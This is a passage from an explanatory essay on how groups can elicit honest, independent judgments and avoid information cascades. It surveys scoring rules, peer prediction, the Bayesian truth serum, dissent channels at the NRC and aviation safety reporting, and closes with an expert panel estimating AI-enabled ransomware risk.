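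Dev will probably lose money on this forecast even if he is right about the risk, because a 40% chance of damage means the damage usually does not occur. An organiser who judged him on this one case would often conclude he had raised a false alarm. Scores become informative only over many forecasts, and a committee that makes a few unusual decisions a year may never have enough.

The economist Robin Hanson turned the idea into a procedure for groups, called the market scoring rule. The group starts with a probability that everyone can see, and each person in turn may change it. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the amount by which her change improved the score, or pays the amount by which it worsened the score. The table applies this to the original cascade example, with a stake of $1,000 and a starting probability of 50% that the drug deserves approval. Ada's and Ben's signals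 favour approval, and Cleo's favours rejection.

| Person | Changes the probability | Payment if the drug deserves approval | Payment if it does not | Expected payment, given what she or he knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | From 50% to 67% | $139 | −$194 | $28 |
| Ben | From 67% to 80% | $71 | −$196 | $18 |
| Cleo | From 80% to 67% | −$71 | $196 | $18 |

In the original example, Cleo copied the others. Here she earns nothing if she leaves the probability at 80%, and she expects to earn $18 if she lowers it, the same amount Ben expected to earn by raising it. So everyone reveals their signal, even though they act in turn.

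The organiser's cost is also limited. Each person's payment starts where the previous one ended, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. If the first probability is 50%, the total cannot exceed a quarter of the stake, however many people take part.

These incentives can easily fail in practice. The result that people will report honestly assumes that they care only about their average earnings, but someone who dislikes risk will stay closer to the consensus than her beliefs justify. An expected gain of $18 is also unlikely to persuade anyone to contradict her boss. A person who can change the probability twice may gain by first misleading the others and then correcting them.

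A prize for the best forecaster can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule, because only a forecaster's rank matters. Suppose nine committee members say the chance of liver damage is 10%, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the outcome. Dev believes the chance is 40%. If he says so, he wins if the damage occurs, which by his own estimate is a 40% chance. If he says 9%, he wins if it doesn't occur, which is a 60% chance. He is therefore more likely to win if he hides information that the committee needs. If he believed the chance of damage was 60%, he would be just as likely to win by saying 100% as by telling the truth.

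Scoring also requires an outcome to check judgments against. If a regulator rejects a drug, nobody finds out how it would have affected patients, so a member who wrongly opposed it is never penalised. Members who know this may find it safest to object. When the outcome will be known too late or never, an organiser has to score people's reports by comparing them with each other.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

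Many groups try to guarantee dissent by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Nobody can hold her objections against her, since the chair asked for them, and the group does not have to wait for a member brave enough to speak up.

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. Decision-makers did better when a devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they received an expert's recommendation without criticism. The evidence was less favourable to dialectical inquiry, in which someone also develops a complete opposing plan.

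An appointed critic is therefore better than none, but may be a poor substitute for a sincere dissenter. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to the problem they were discussing than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related experiment published the same year, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

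Cascade theory suggests one reason for the difference. An appointed critic would object whatever she privately thought, so her colleagues can learn only from her arguments. A sincere dissenter's objection also suggests that she has strong evidence.

Nemeth's experiments measured the quantity and quality of people's ideas, not how often groups reached a correct answer. Sincere dissent could therefore make a group more inventive without making it more accurate, especially if the dissenter is wrong. A chair also cannot make someone sincerely disagree. But if she has collected private estimates beforehand, she can find the member whose estimate is furthest from the rest and ask that person to explain it first. This gives the dissenter some of the protection of an official role, and the other members know that the dissent is sincere.

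A devil's advocate is probably most useful when those estimates all agree. Nobody has a dissenting view to voice then, so the group can benefit from arguments that no member would have made unprompted. In the hidden-profile example, Ada, Ben and Cleo all started at 67%, and someone assigned to look for reasons to reject the drug might have brought out the three unfavourable findings.

### A formal channel for dissent

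Some organisations give employees a right to object and promise them an answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a procedure for "differing professional opinions". An employee who disagrees with an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy matter explains her reasons in writing. If the submission qualifies, a panel of three reviews it, including one member chosen from names she suggested. A senior manager then decides what to do and explains the decision, which she can appeal to a higher level. She can also ask the agency to publish the case.

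The procedure makes it easier for her to dissent and makes the agency respond to her evidence instead of just outvoting her, but it does not reward her for being right. Because it applies to positions the agency has already taken, it usually comes too late to influence the original decision. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, lets employees object to a document while it is still a draft.

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, used the first procedure in the 1990s to argue that cracked tubes in steam generators were more dangerous than the agency assumed. In 2001, a group from the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that the NRC could keep its general approach to the tubes, which Hopenfeld considered unacceptable. But the group agreed with him that the agency had not settled important technical questions, and said that several of his concerns needed more research.

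Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that new information about nearby faults showed that an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He said the plant should not operate until its owner had resolved the problem. A panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. The case became public, so outside experts could examine both sides' reasoning.

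Employees do not always trust the protection. In surveys for the NRC's inspector general, some who had raised differing views said that doing so had harmed them at work. In 2018 the agency's staff completed a study of reprisals and the fear of reprisals. The survey responses do not prove retaliation, since a manager might have rated the same person poorly anyway. But the fear is enough to keep people quiet, even if it is unjustified.

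Some dissenters also go around the official channel. In 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens to make plants correct a weakness in their power supply. An organisation that counts only formal objections would miss such cases, and a year without objections could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to file. The same is true when no employee of an AI company objects to a release. An anonymous survey on whether staff have kept a safety concern to themselves would help distinguish agreement from fear.

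## How can honest judgments be rewarded when the truth cannot be checked?

If a government never adopted a policy, nobody can score an estimate of what it would have done. Nor can anyone score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a subject where feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for it are hard to find.

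Accurate judgments about rare events are hard to reward reliably, even when everyone can see the outcomes. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening in each case, and Ada says 1% while Ben says 2%. Ada gets a better Brier score on average, but the difference is so small that it takes about 1,600 independent cases before she has a 98% chance of being ahead.

Paying people for agreeing with each other gives anyone with unusual evidence a reason to hide it, much as Hung and Plott's conformity pay did. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser compare the result to an information cascade in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). A customer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next customer to have a good one, so if her pay depends on agreement, she will keep the complaint to herself.

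### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Miller and colleagues proposed a method called peer prediction. The organiser turns Ada's report into a forecast of what Ben will report, then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast.

Their main example can be adapted to reports about a device that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Ada and Ben inspect it separately. Each inspection has an 85% chance of finding no problem if the device is sound and a 45% chance if it is flawed.

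| What Ada finds | Chance that Ben finds no problem | Chance that Ben finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 71% | 29% |
| A problem | 54% | 46% |

Suppose Ada finds a problem. Ben is still more likely to find nothing, so if she earned money for matching him, she would report no problem. Under peer prediction, the organiser looks up the row for her report and pays her the logarithm of the probability it gives to Ben's actual report. If Ben is honest, her expected scores are

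"problem": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

"no problem": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

She therefore does better by telling the truth. If she had found nothing, telling the truth would earn her −0.60 and lying would earn her −0.66. Honesty is an equilibrium because neither inspector can gain by lying while the other is honest. The organiser can add a constant so that nobody owes money, and multiply the scores to make a careful inspection worth the effort.

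The method also works when people report in turn. The organiser updates the probabilities after each report and scores each person's report against the next person's. If two earlier inspectors found nothing, Ada still does best to report the problem she found, so the copying never starts. However, the last person has nobody to be scored against. If her report is unreliable, the person before her has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone before them. Miller and colleagues suggest having the last three people report simultaneously and scoring each of them against another of the three.

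### Paying for surprisingly common answers

To use peer prediction, an organiser has to know how likely each finding is. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't need this, called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

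The average here is a geometric mean. Each person also receives a score for her predictions, and she maximises that score by stating what she really expects.

Suppose 30% of a large group of experts say that a system is unsafe, but the experts predicted, on average, that 15% would. The answer "unsafe" scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and "safe" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than the experts predicted.

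To see why this encourages honesty, suppose that 30% of experts notice a fault if the system is unsafe, and 5% think they notice one if it is safe. Before anyone looks, the chance that it is unsafe is one in three. Ada notices a fault, which raises her probability that the system is unsafe to 75%, so she expects 24% of her colleagues to notice one too. Ben notices nothing, so he puts the probability at 27% and expects only 12% to notice a fault. If the system is unsafe, the average prediction is about 15% and the true share is 30%, as above.

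| | Expected score for "unsafe" | Expected score for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, who noticed a fault | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Ben, who noticed nothing | −0.45 | 0.01 |

Ada and Ben both do best by reporting what they saw. Ada's own observation is evidence that others saw the same thing, so she expects her answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Ben expects the same of his answer. Under the model's assumptions, people therefore expect their honest answer to be the surprisingly common one.

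This holds only on average. If the system is unsafe, Ben scores −0.19 for an honest answer, so a low score in one case does not show that someone lied.

### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

The same two questions can help a group decide what to believe, whether or not anyone gets paid. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

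A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. The rule correctly selects "no" because it gets more votes than people predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, since the two sides were about equally confident.

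In the example with Ada and Ben, a large group always has a majority for "safe", whether or not the system is safe, but the surprisingly popular answer is correct in both cases. With a panel of ten, choosing the surprisingly popular answer would miss 15% of unsafe systems and raise a false alarm about 9% of safe ones. A majority vote of the same ten would miss 95% of unsafe systems.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

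The gains varied widely by subject. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people usually predicted a fairly even split, so the rule could overturn few majorities. The rule helps most in cases like the art study, where both professionals and laypeople tended to guess low because expensive works are rare. An average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

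The rule assumes that an unexpectedly common view reflects evidence about the question. If 10% of a panel believe a mistaken theory and the panel predicts that only 5% do, the rule picks that theory. A chair could more safely treat the rule's result as a warning that a minority may know something, and ask that minority for its reasons.

### Predicting what another panel will say

Under reciprocal scoring, people forecast a number and earn more the closer they come to a separate panel's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if the panel consists of forecasters with good records, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth.

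They tested this on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The control group could win a prize only by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also covered people's estimates of the range of possible outcomes, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better (P = 0.03).

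This is good evidence that a skilled panel can stand in for the truth, but the experiment did not test the hardest case, where nobody ever learns the outcome. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Without known outcomes, the panel would lack that incentive, and all the participants would be trying to predict one another's answers.

Karger and colleagues' second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. Most of these estimates could not be checked against an outcome, because they concerned policies the government might never adopt. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies were highly correlated (0.83).

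Agreement between teams that read the same published research does not show that they were right. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of bans on large gatherings, but gave less support to the forecasters' choice of stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15%.

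Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using evidence that only they have. Suppose Ada finds a foreign-language report that raises her estimate of a risk from 10% to 40%, and each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. If anyone finds it, the whole team moves to 40%. With 50 people on that team, someone almost certainly will, so Ada scores best by forecasting 40%. With five, there is a 59% chance that nobody will, so she scores best by forecasting 22%. The method therefore works better for summarizing widely available evidence than for eliciting the private signals that a cascade hides.

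### Letting the last forecast stand in for the truth

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) adapts Hanson's market scoring rule to questions whose answers nobody can check. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the final forecast as the truth and pays each earlier forecaster for how much she improved on the forecast before hers. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

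If the final forecast is r and someone moves the probability from p to q, she earns

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the original cascade example, Cleo can again leave the forecast at 80% and earn nothing, or lower it to 67% to reflect her signal for rejection. If she lowers it, she gains 0.28 if the final forecast is 33% and loses 0.11 if it is 89%. She believes the probability is 67%, so she also expects the final forecast to average 67%. Her expected gain from lowering the forecast is therefore 0.05, so she reveals her signal.

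People near the end receive a flat fee because they could influence the forecast that would otherwise determine their pay. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two cautious ones that match exactly, so a late forecaster would be tempted to push the final person towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula implies that six later forecasters are enough to remove that temptation when signals have a precision of 2/3, so in a committee of seven, only the first speaker's pay would depend on her forecast.

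A simpler idea is to run an ordinary prediction market and settle it at its own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a share is worth. Researchers once settled a market this way. Traders had bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, but the replications took too long. The traders were right about 75% of the findings. But they had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how people would behave if they knew that only the closing price mattered.

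### How the payments can fail

Honesty is usually only one of several equilibria. If every inspector in the peer-prediction example always reports "no problem", each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34. That is better than the −0.63 they average by being honest, and they don't have to inspect anything.

Miller and colleagues suggest funding each person's payment from someone else's, so that the group cannot profit from colluding. The organiser can also wait until the reports are in to choose who is scored against whom, and occasionally bring in an outside expert. But with balanced payments, honest and lazy inspectors both earn zero on average, so the lazy ones are paid the same for less effort. Self-resolving markets do better because people who all repeat the same forecast add no improvement and earn nothing, which is less than they would expect to earn by being honest.

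For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues rely partly on participants' reputations. If everyone knows that at least one participant always does the research, the others must do it too to match her answers. They also recommend keeping team members anonymous, since friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance.

The methods also assume that people share the same prior. Suppose Ada thinks 90% of devices are sound, but the organiser's table assumes 50%. After finding a problem, she still thinks Ben has a 73% chance of finding nothing. That is closer to the table's row for "no problem", so she does better by lying. To fix this, Miller and colleagues propose letting people state their priors before they inspect anything. With the Bayesian truth serum, the organiser does not need to know the prior, but respondents still have to share one.

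Knowing one's colleagues causes a similar problem. If Ada can tell from Ben's past votes what he will say, she can earn more by predicting him than by reporting her evidence. Miller and colleagues liken this to a "yes man" who tells the boss what the boss already thinks, and they say no scoring rule can fully separate what Ada knows about the question from what she knows about Ben. This is a serious weakness for a standing committee, whose members know each other well. Scoring each member against someone chosen at random from a large pool would reduce it.

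The Bayesian truth serum is also difficult to use with small panels, because its guarantee depends on a large number of respondents. In a group of five, one person's answer changes the actual share of people giving that answer by 20 percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2012 version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes that works for small groups.

Few participants will check the mathematics behind these rules, but they only need to believe that the rules reward honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest having independent experts vouch for this. Even so, an honest person who loses money through bad luck may conclude that the rule punishes honesty.

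### Do the payments make people more honest?

Surveys provide the most encouraging evidence. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they recognised names and terms, some of them invented. People paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did. Some of them received no explanation of the payments but still made fewer false claims as the survey went on, so people may be able to learn the incentives without understanding the formula.

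In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) also found that the method made answers more honest. They used questions for which they knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed, so they could measure honesty without identifying individual liars.

Srinivasan and colleagues, however, describe the experimental results for such payments as mixed, and they had not yet tested their own market. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, people who played a repeated reporting game for peer-prediction payments often settled on uninformative reports, even when honesty would have paid more. Without those payments, most players consistently told the truth.

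The payments may therefore do more harm than good when people have no reason to lie. People on expert committees often have a reason, but small payments are unlikely to outweigh the professional harm that members risk by dissenting. Without paying anyone, a chair could ask members to predict their colleagues' answers, then compare the predictions with the actual answers to find views that are more common than the group expected.

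## Does publishing private evidence stop cascades?

Instead of paying people for honest reports, a group can find out what they know more directly by asking everyone to record their evidence alongside their decision. In the basic cascade model, this solves the problem completely, because people who see each other's evidence eventually correct any early mistakes. It works only if people keep gathering evidence and are willing to share it.

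### What changes when signals are visible

When signals are visible, Dev can count Cleo's signal even if she copied Ada and Ben's choice, so a signal against that choice weakens the herd instead of being lost.

When signals are published, herds still form, and some are wrong. But two-thirds of signals are correct, so the lead of correct signals over wrong ones grows by one for every three people, on average. If the first two signals are wrong, it takes only six more people, on average, for the correct signals to catch up. With published signals, the 51st person in line is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the 101st about 0.027% of the time. When people see only earlier choices, both are wrong 20% of the time.

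Bikhchandani and colleagues compare how much seeing other people's choices and seeing their private signals each eventually improve on acting alone. In the 1992 version of the model, where undecided people toss a coin, seeing choices brings only 14% of the improvement that seeing signals would bring at this precision. It brings at most half at any precision.

### Grades, probabilities and reasons

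People who cannot publish their evidence can still report more than yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose from evenly spaced grades between 0% and 100%, and whose loss grows with the squared distance between their grade and the truth. Each person then picks the grade closest to her own probability estimate. The table applies this to signals of precision 2/3.

| Number of grades | When copying starts | Share of herds that are wrong |
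|---|---|---|
| 2 (0 or 100%) | When one answer leads by two signals | 20% |
| 3 (adding 50%) | At once | Everyone picks 50% |
| 5 (steps of 25 points) | When one answer leads by four signals | 6% |
| 11 (steps of 10 points) | When one answer leads by six signals | 1.5% |

Adding a middle grade to a yes-or-no choice makes the choice less informative. Ada's probability is either 67% or 33%, and both are closer to 50% than to 0% or 100%, so she picks the middle whatever her signal. Nobody learns anything from her choice, so everyone after her also picks the middle. A form that offers only "yes", "no" and "undecided" could have this effect. The scale must be much finer when evidence is weak. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that, at a signal precision of 51%, 49 grades worked no better than three.

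Even an exact probability doesn't show what evidence it is based on. Suppose Ada and Ben both say 67% because they have read the same trial. If Cleo treats their estimates as independent, she arrives at 80%, although the trial supports only 67%. If they had named the trial, she would have counted it once.

### When to release new evidence

Because herds are fragile, an organiser can also break one by publishing new evidence. The timing matters when people see only each other's choices. Suppose she can publish one extra test of precision 2/3. If she publishes it before Ada decides, the eventual share of wrong herds stays at 20%, because people start copying sooner. If she waits until a herd has formed, the share falls to about 15%. A result that contradicts the herd leads people to rely on their own evidence again, and one that agrees with it makes the herd more likely to be right.

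An early release can even do harm. If the test is 70% accurate, it outweighs any single person's signal, so Ada and everyone after her follow it and are wrong 30% of the time. Without the release, Ada and Ben would be wrong slightly more often, but everyone from Cleo onwards would be wrong less often. In this example, an early release helps people far down the line only if it is more than 80% accurate.

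Releasing strong evidence early can keep other people's private signals hidden, but that is a poor reason to hold it back, because everyone who decides before its release has to do without it. If people can see each other's signals, early release adds evidence without hiding any.

### Making some people decide for themselves

If people cannot show their signals, an organiser can make some of them act on their signals alone, so that their choices reveal what they know. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied what happens when a planner, or a firm selling a product, forces some people, whom he called guinea pigs, to decide early. He suggested that firms may use promotions to try to overcome herding in this way.

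The table shows the effect in a line of 100 people with signals of precision 2/3. The guinea pigs choose first, without seeing each other's choices, and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices.

| Guinea pigs | Share of later people who are wrong, in the long run | Average number of wrong choices among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 14% | 15.5 |
| 11 | 9% | 11.6 |
| 19 | 5% | 10.3 |
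| 31 | 2% | 11.8 |

The best number of guinea pigs for a line of 100 people is nineteen. Together they make about two more mistakes than they would have in an ordinary line, while the other 81 make about twelve fewer. Everyone would rather be among the 81, so the organiser has to compel or compensate the guinea pigs. The best number grows slowly with the length of the line, reaching only about fifty for 1,000 people.

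The trade-off arises when each person bears the consequences of her own choice, as a patient does when choosing a treatment. A committee makes one decision for everybody, so a member loses nothing if her own vote is wrong but the majority is right. The committee can therefore make every member a guinea pig by having them all vote simultaneously.

People who act on their own signals can inform those after them even if they don't come first and nobody knows who they are. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) studies a line in which each person has some chance of being a "revealer", who ignores the others and follows her own signal. Later people know these chances but not which people were revealers. They can still learn from how often someone goes against the crowd. If each signal has a 2/3 chance of being right, two-thirds of revealers will contradict a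 wrong herd, but only one-third will contradict a correct one.

If revealers become rare too quickly, there may be too few to expose a wrong herd. If they stay common, their own mistakes never die out. Peres and colleagues proved that the best compromise is for the person in position t to be a revealer with probability c/t, for some constant c. The chance that she chooses wrongly then shrinks towards κ/t, where

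κ = 1 / (1 + x(ln x − 1)), with x = (R − 1)/ln R

and R is the odds that a signal is right. At precision 2/3, R is 2, which makes κ about 11.6 and c about 35. So roughly the first 35 people would all follow their own signals, as would about one in three people around the 100th position and one in 29 around the 1,000th. Far down the line, nearly all the remaining mistakes are the revealers' own.

Stubborn people reveal some of their private evidence by acting on it instead of following the crowd, as they did in the cascade experiments. But Peres and colleagues point out that modest overconfidence may not be enough to stop a wrong cascade. In an earlier model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch, wrong herds could still last forever if overconfident people gave the crowd any weight.

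### Asking the person in front

People could also ask each other what they know. In *Social Learning with Questions*, Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018) showed that it is enough in principle for each person to ask the person just before them one yes-or-no question, following a guidebook that everyone knows.

The scheme tests whether the private signals in a herd are consistent with the herd's choice. If approval is right, three people in a row will all have signals for approval 30% of the time, but if it is wrong, only 4% of the time. People in an approval herd use their questions to pass along whether three such signals in a row have occurred. If they haven't after long enough, approval becomes more likely wrong than right, and someone leaves the herd. The chance of a wrong choice then falls towards zero as more people decide in turn.

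Most people who ask gain nothing, because the information they pass on cannot change their own decision. The scheme therefore needs questions to be free and people to be helpful. Schoenebeck and colleagues also assume truthful answers because someone who has already decided gains nothing by lying, but a committee member might lie to protect their reputation.

In *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, Cao and Hirshleifer (2002) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In one version of their model, each person can pay to learn everything that the person before her knows, including what that person learned from others. However small the price, somebody eventually decides not to pay, because once the evidence looks strong, another conversation is unlikely to change her choice, and she doesn't count the benefit to people who might later have asked her. People after her can then no longer learn what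 earlier people had passed along.

Talking about results may not help either, because people can only report on what somebody has tried. Suppose doctors choose in turn between an old treatment with a known benefit of 1 and a new one that has a 45% chance of a benefit of 2 and otherwise has a benefit of 0. Each doctor has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. If Ada's signal favours the new treatment, she tries it, and everyone learns its benefit. If her signal is against it, she uses the old one. Ben then uses the old one too, even if his signal favours the new treatment, because the two signals cancel and leave the new treatment's chance of being better at 45%. Everyone after him does the same. If the new treatment is better, there is therefore a one-in-three chance that nobody ever tries it, however openly the doctors discuss their results.

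When results vary from patient to patient, Cao and Hirshleifer found that a wrong herd could form even after people had tried both options many times. Such herds sometimes break up without outside news, but they can also last forever. In some of their numerical examples, talking about results made decisions less accurate on average, because people started copying sooner and their choices revealed less. Delaying news of the results could improve decisions, as could delaying the extra test described above.

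### Sending the evidence to a coordinator

A coordinator can collect the evidence without relying on a chain of conversations. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (Wei and Anastasopoulos, 2023) describes a coordinator that publishes its rules in advance. Each person decides whether to join before she sees her signal. If she joins, she pays a fee, privately reports her signal, and receives a recommendation based on all the reports so far. Others see what she does but not what she reported.

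A participant has a reason to report truthfully because her report shapes the advice she gets. Wei and Anastasopoulos proved that some set of rules always leaves people better off overall, earns the coordinator a profit, and makes no one worse off for joining.

The fees have to be modest. At precision 2/3, the first four people gain nothing from pooled signals, because they can already learn as much as they can use from earlier choices. Later people can stay out and copy those who joined, whose choices now reflect the coordinator's evidence. The scheme also requires a large penalty for anyone who doesn't follow the recommendation. A professional body could collect reports from its members this way, but it would struggle to make a doctor take its advice.

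### How public evidence can crowd out private evidence

Publishing evidence can also make people rely too little on their own private evidence. Morris and Shin (2002) made the best-known argument for this in *Social Value of Public Information*, with central banks in mind. In their model, everyone estimates a quantity at the same time, using a public report and a private signal. Each person wants to be close to both the truth and everyone else's estimate. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1.

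Precision here means one divided by the variance of the error. If the public report has precision α and each private signal has precision β, someone who wanted only to be accurate would give the report a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it

α / (α + β(1 − r))

which is larger. The report is the one thing they know that everyone else has seen, so it helps them guess what others will say. Any error in it therefore affects everybody's estimate more than it should.

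Suppose r is 0.75. Compared with publishing nothing, a report one-eighth as precise as a private signal raises the average squared error by a third. A report half as precise leaves the error unchanged, and an equally precise report cuts it by about a third.

More precise public information does harm in this model only if r is above one half and

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

The right-hand side is never below 8, so publication does harm only if each person's private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public report. That would be unusual when a regulator publishes a large study. Svensson (2005) argued in a reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model actually supports transparency. The harm also depends on people wanting to match each other, whereas a cascade can start among people who care only about being right.

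A simpler kind of crowding out, in which people gather less private information, is more worrying for anyone who wants to publish evidence. Morris and Shin note that people who give less weight to private information have less reason to pay for it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues add that even a small cost eventually stops people from gathering any. Making signals public doesn't change this. If signals had a cost in the original line, only Ada would buy one, as in Ivanik and Lukyanov's example without a bonus. Everybody would then be wrong 33% of the time, compared with 20% in a cascade with free signals.

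An organiser who publishes evidence as it comes in also needs to make sure people keep looking for more. She could assign each person a separate part of the work, or publish nothing until everyone has submitted their own findings.

### Why people withhold evidence

People also withhold evidence when publishing it would hurt them. Suppose a company runs thirty tests of a drug that does not deserve approval, and each test has a 2/3 chance of being right. About ten will favour approval by chance. If the company publishes only those ten, a reader who starts at even odds and assumes there were no other tests will put the odds that the drug deserves approval above 1,000 to 1.

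A duty to publish every result prevents this, provided an outsider can find out how many tests there were. It works less well for evidence that leaves no trace. If a pilot misreads a runway sign, notices in time and takes off safely, everyone else sees an ordinary departure. Only she knows that the sign is confusing, and reporting it may mean admitting to a violation.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives her a reason to report it anyway. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, started the programme in 1975 after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed that parts of the aviation system were not sharing information, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that people would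 not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can send NASA a report. NASA removes whatever could identify the people involved and returns the name section of the form to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names included. According to the FAA, nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

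The receipt also gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record it, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
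- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

People must still file any reports that other rules require, so the voluntary programme mainly adds evidence that mandatory reporting would miss.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, puts the more recent figure above 10,000 a month and the total at over 2.3 million. NASA publishes the reports, without names, in a searchable database, so a pilot can learn about a hazard from a stranger's account.

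These numbers suggest that people trust the system, but they do not measure how many accidents it has prevented. Pilots earn the immunity by filing a report, whether or not it contains anything new, and AOPA notes that they often file to protect themselves. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency also does not check whether the reports are true. Unlike Dev, who knew how precise Cleo's signal was, a reader cannot know how precise a report is and has to treat it as a reason to investigate.

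A change in the number of reports also does not show whether flying has become safer. When reports to a separate programme for charter operators fell in 2025, the foundation behind it said safety might have improved, or employees might have stopped taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought the second explanation could be more likely, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

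## How have panels been used to estimate the risks of AI?

AI has caused too few large disasters for anyone to work out its risks by counting them, so estimates depend heavily on judgment. Since 2025, researchers have used the IDEA protocol and the Delphi method to collect these judgments, first from human experts and then from AI models. In both methods, panelists make their first estimates privately so that they can't copy each other, but it is much less clear what the later rounds add.

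### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the risk of each attack into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They then needed to know how each factor would change if the attackers had better AI.

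SaferAI asked a human panel about only one of the nine attacks, in which criminals break into a small or medium-sized company, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to imagine that a particular hacking task was the hardest one an AI system could solve, then estimate each part of the risk for criminals who had that system. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities for each of five tasks. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and the expert's reasons.

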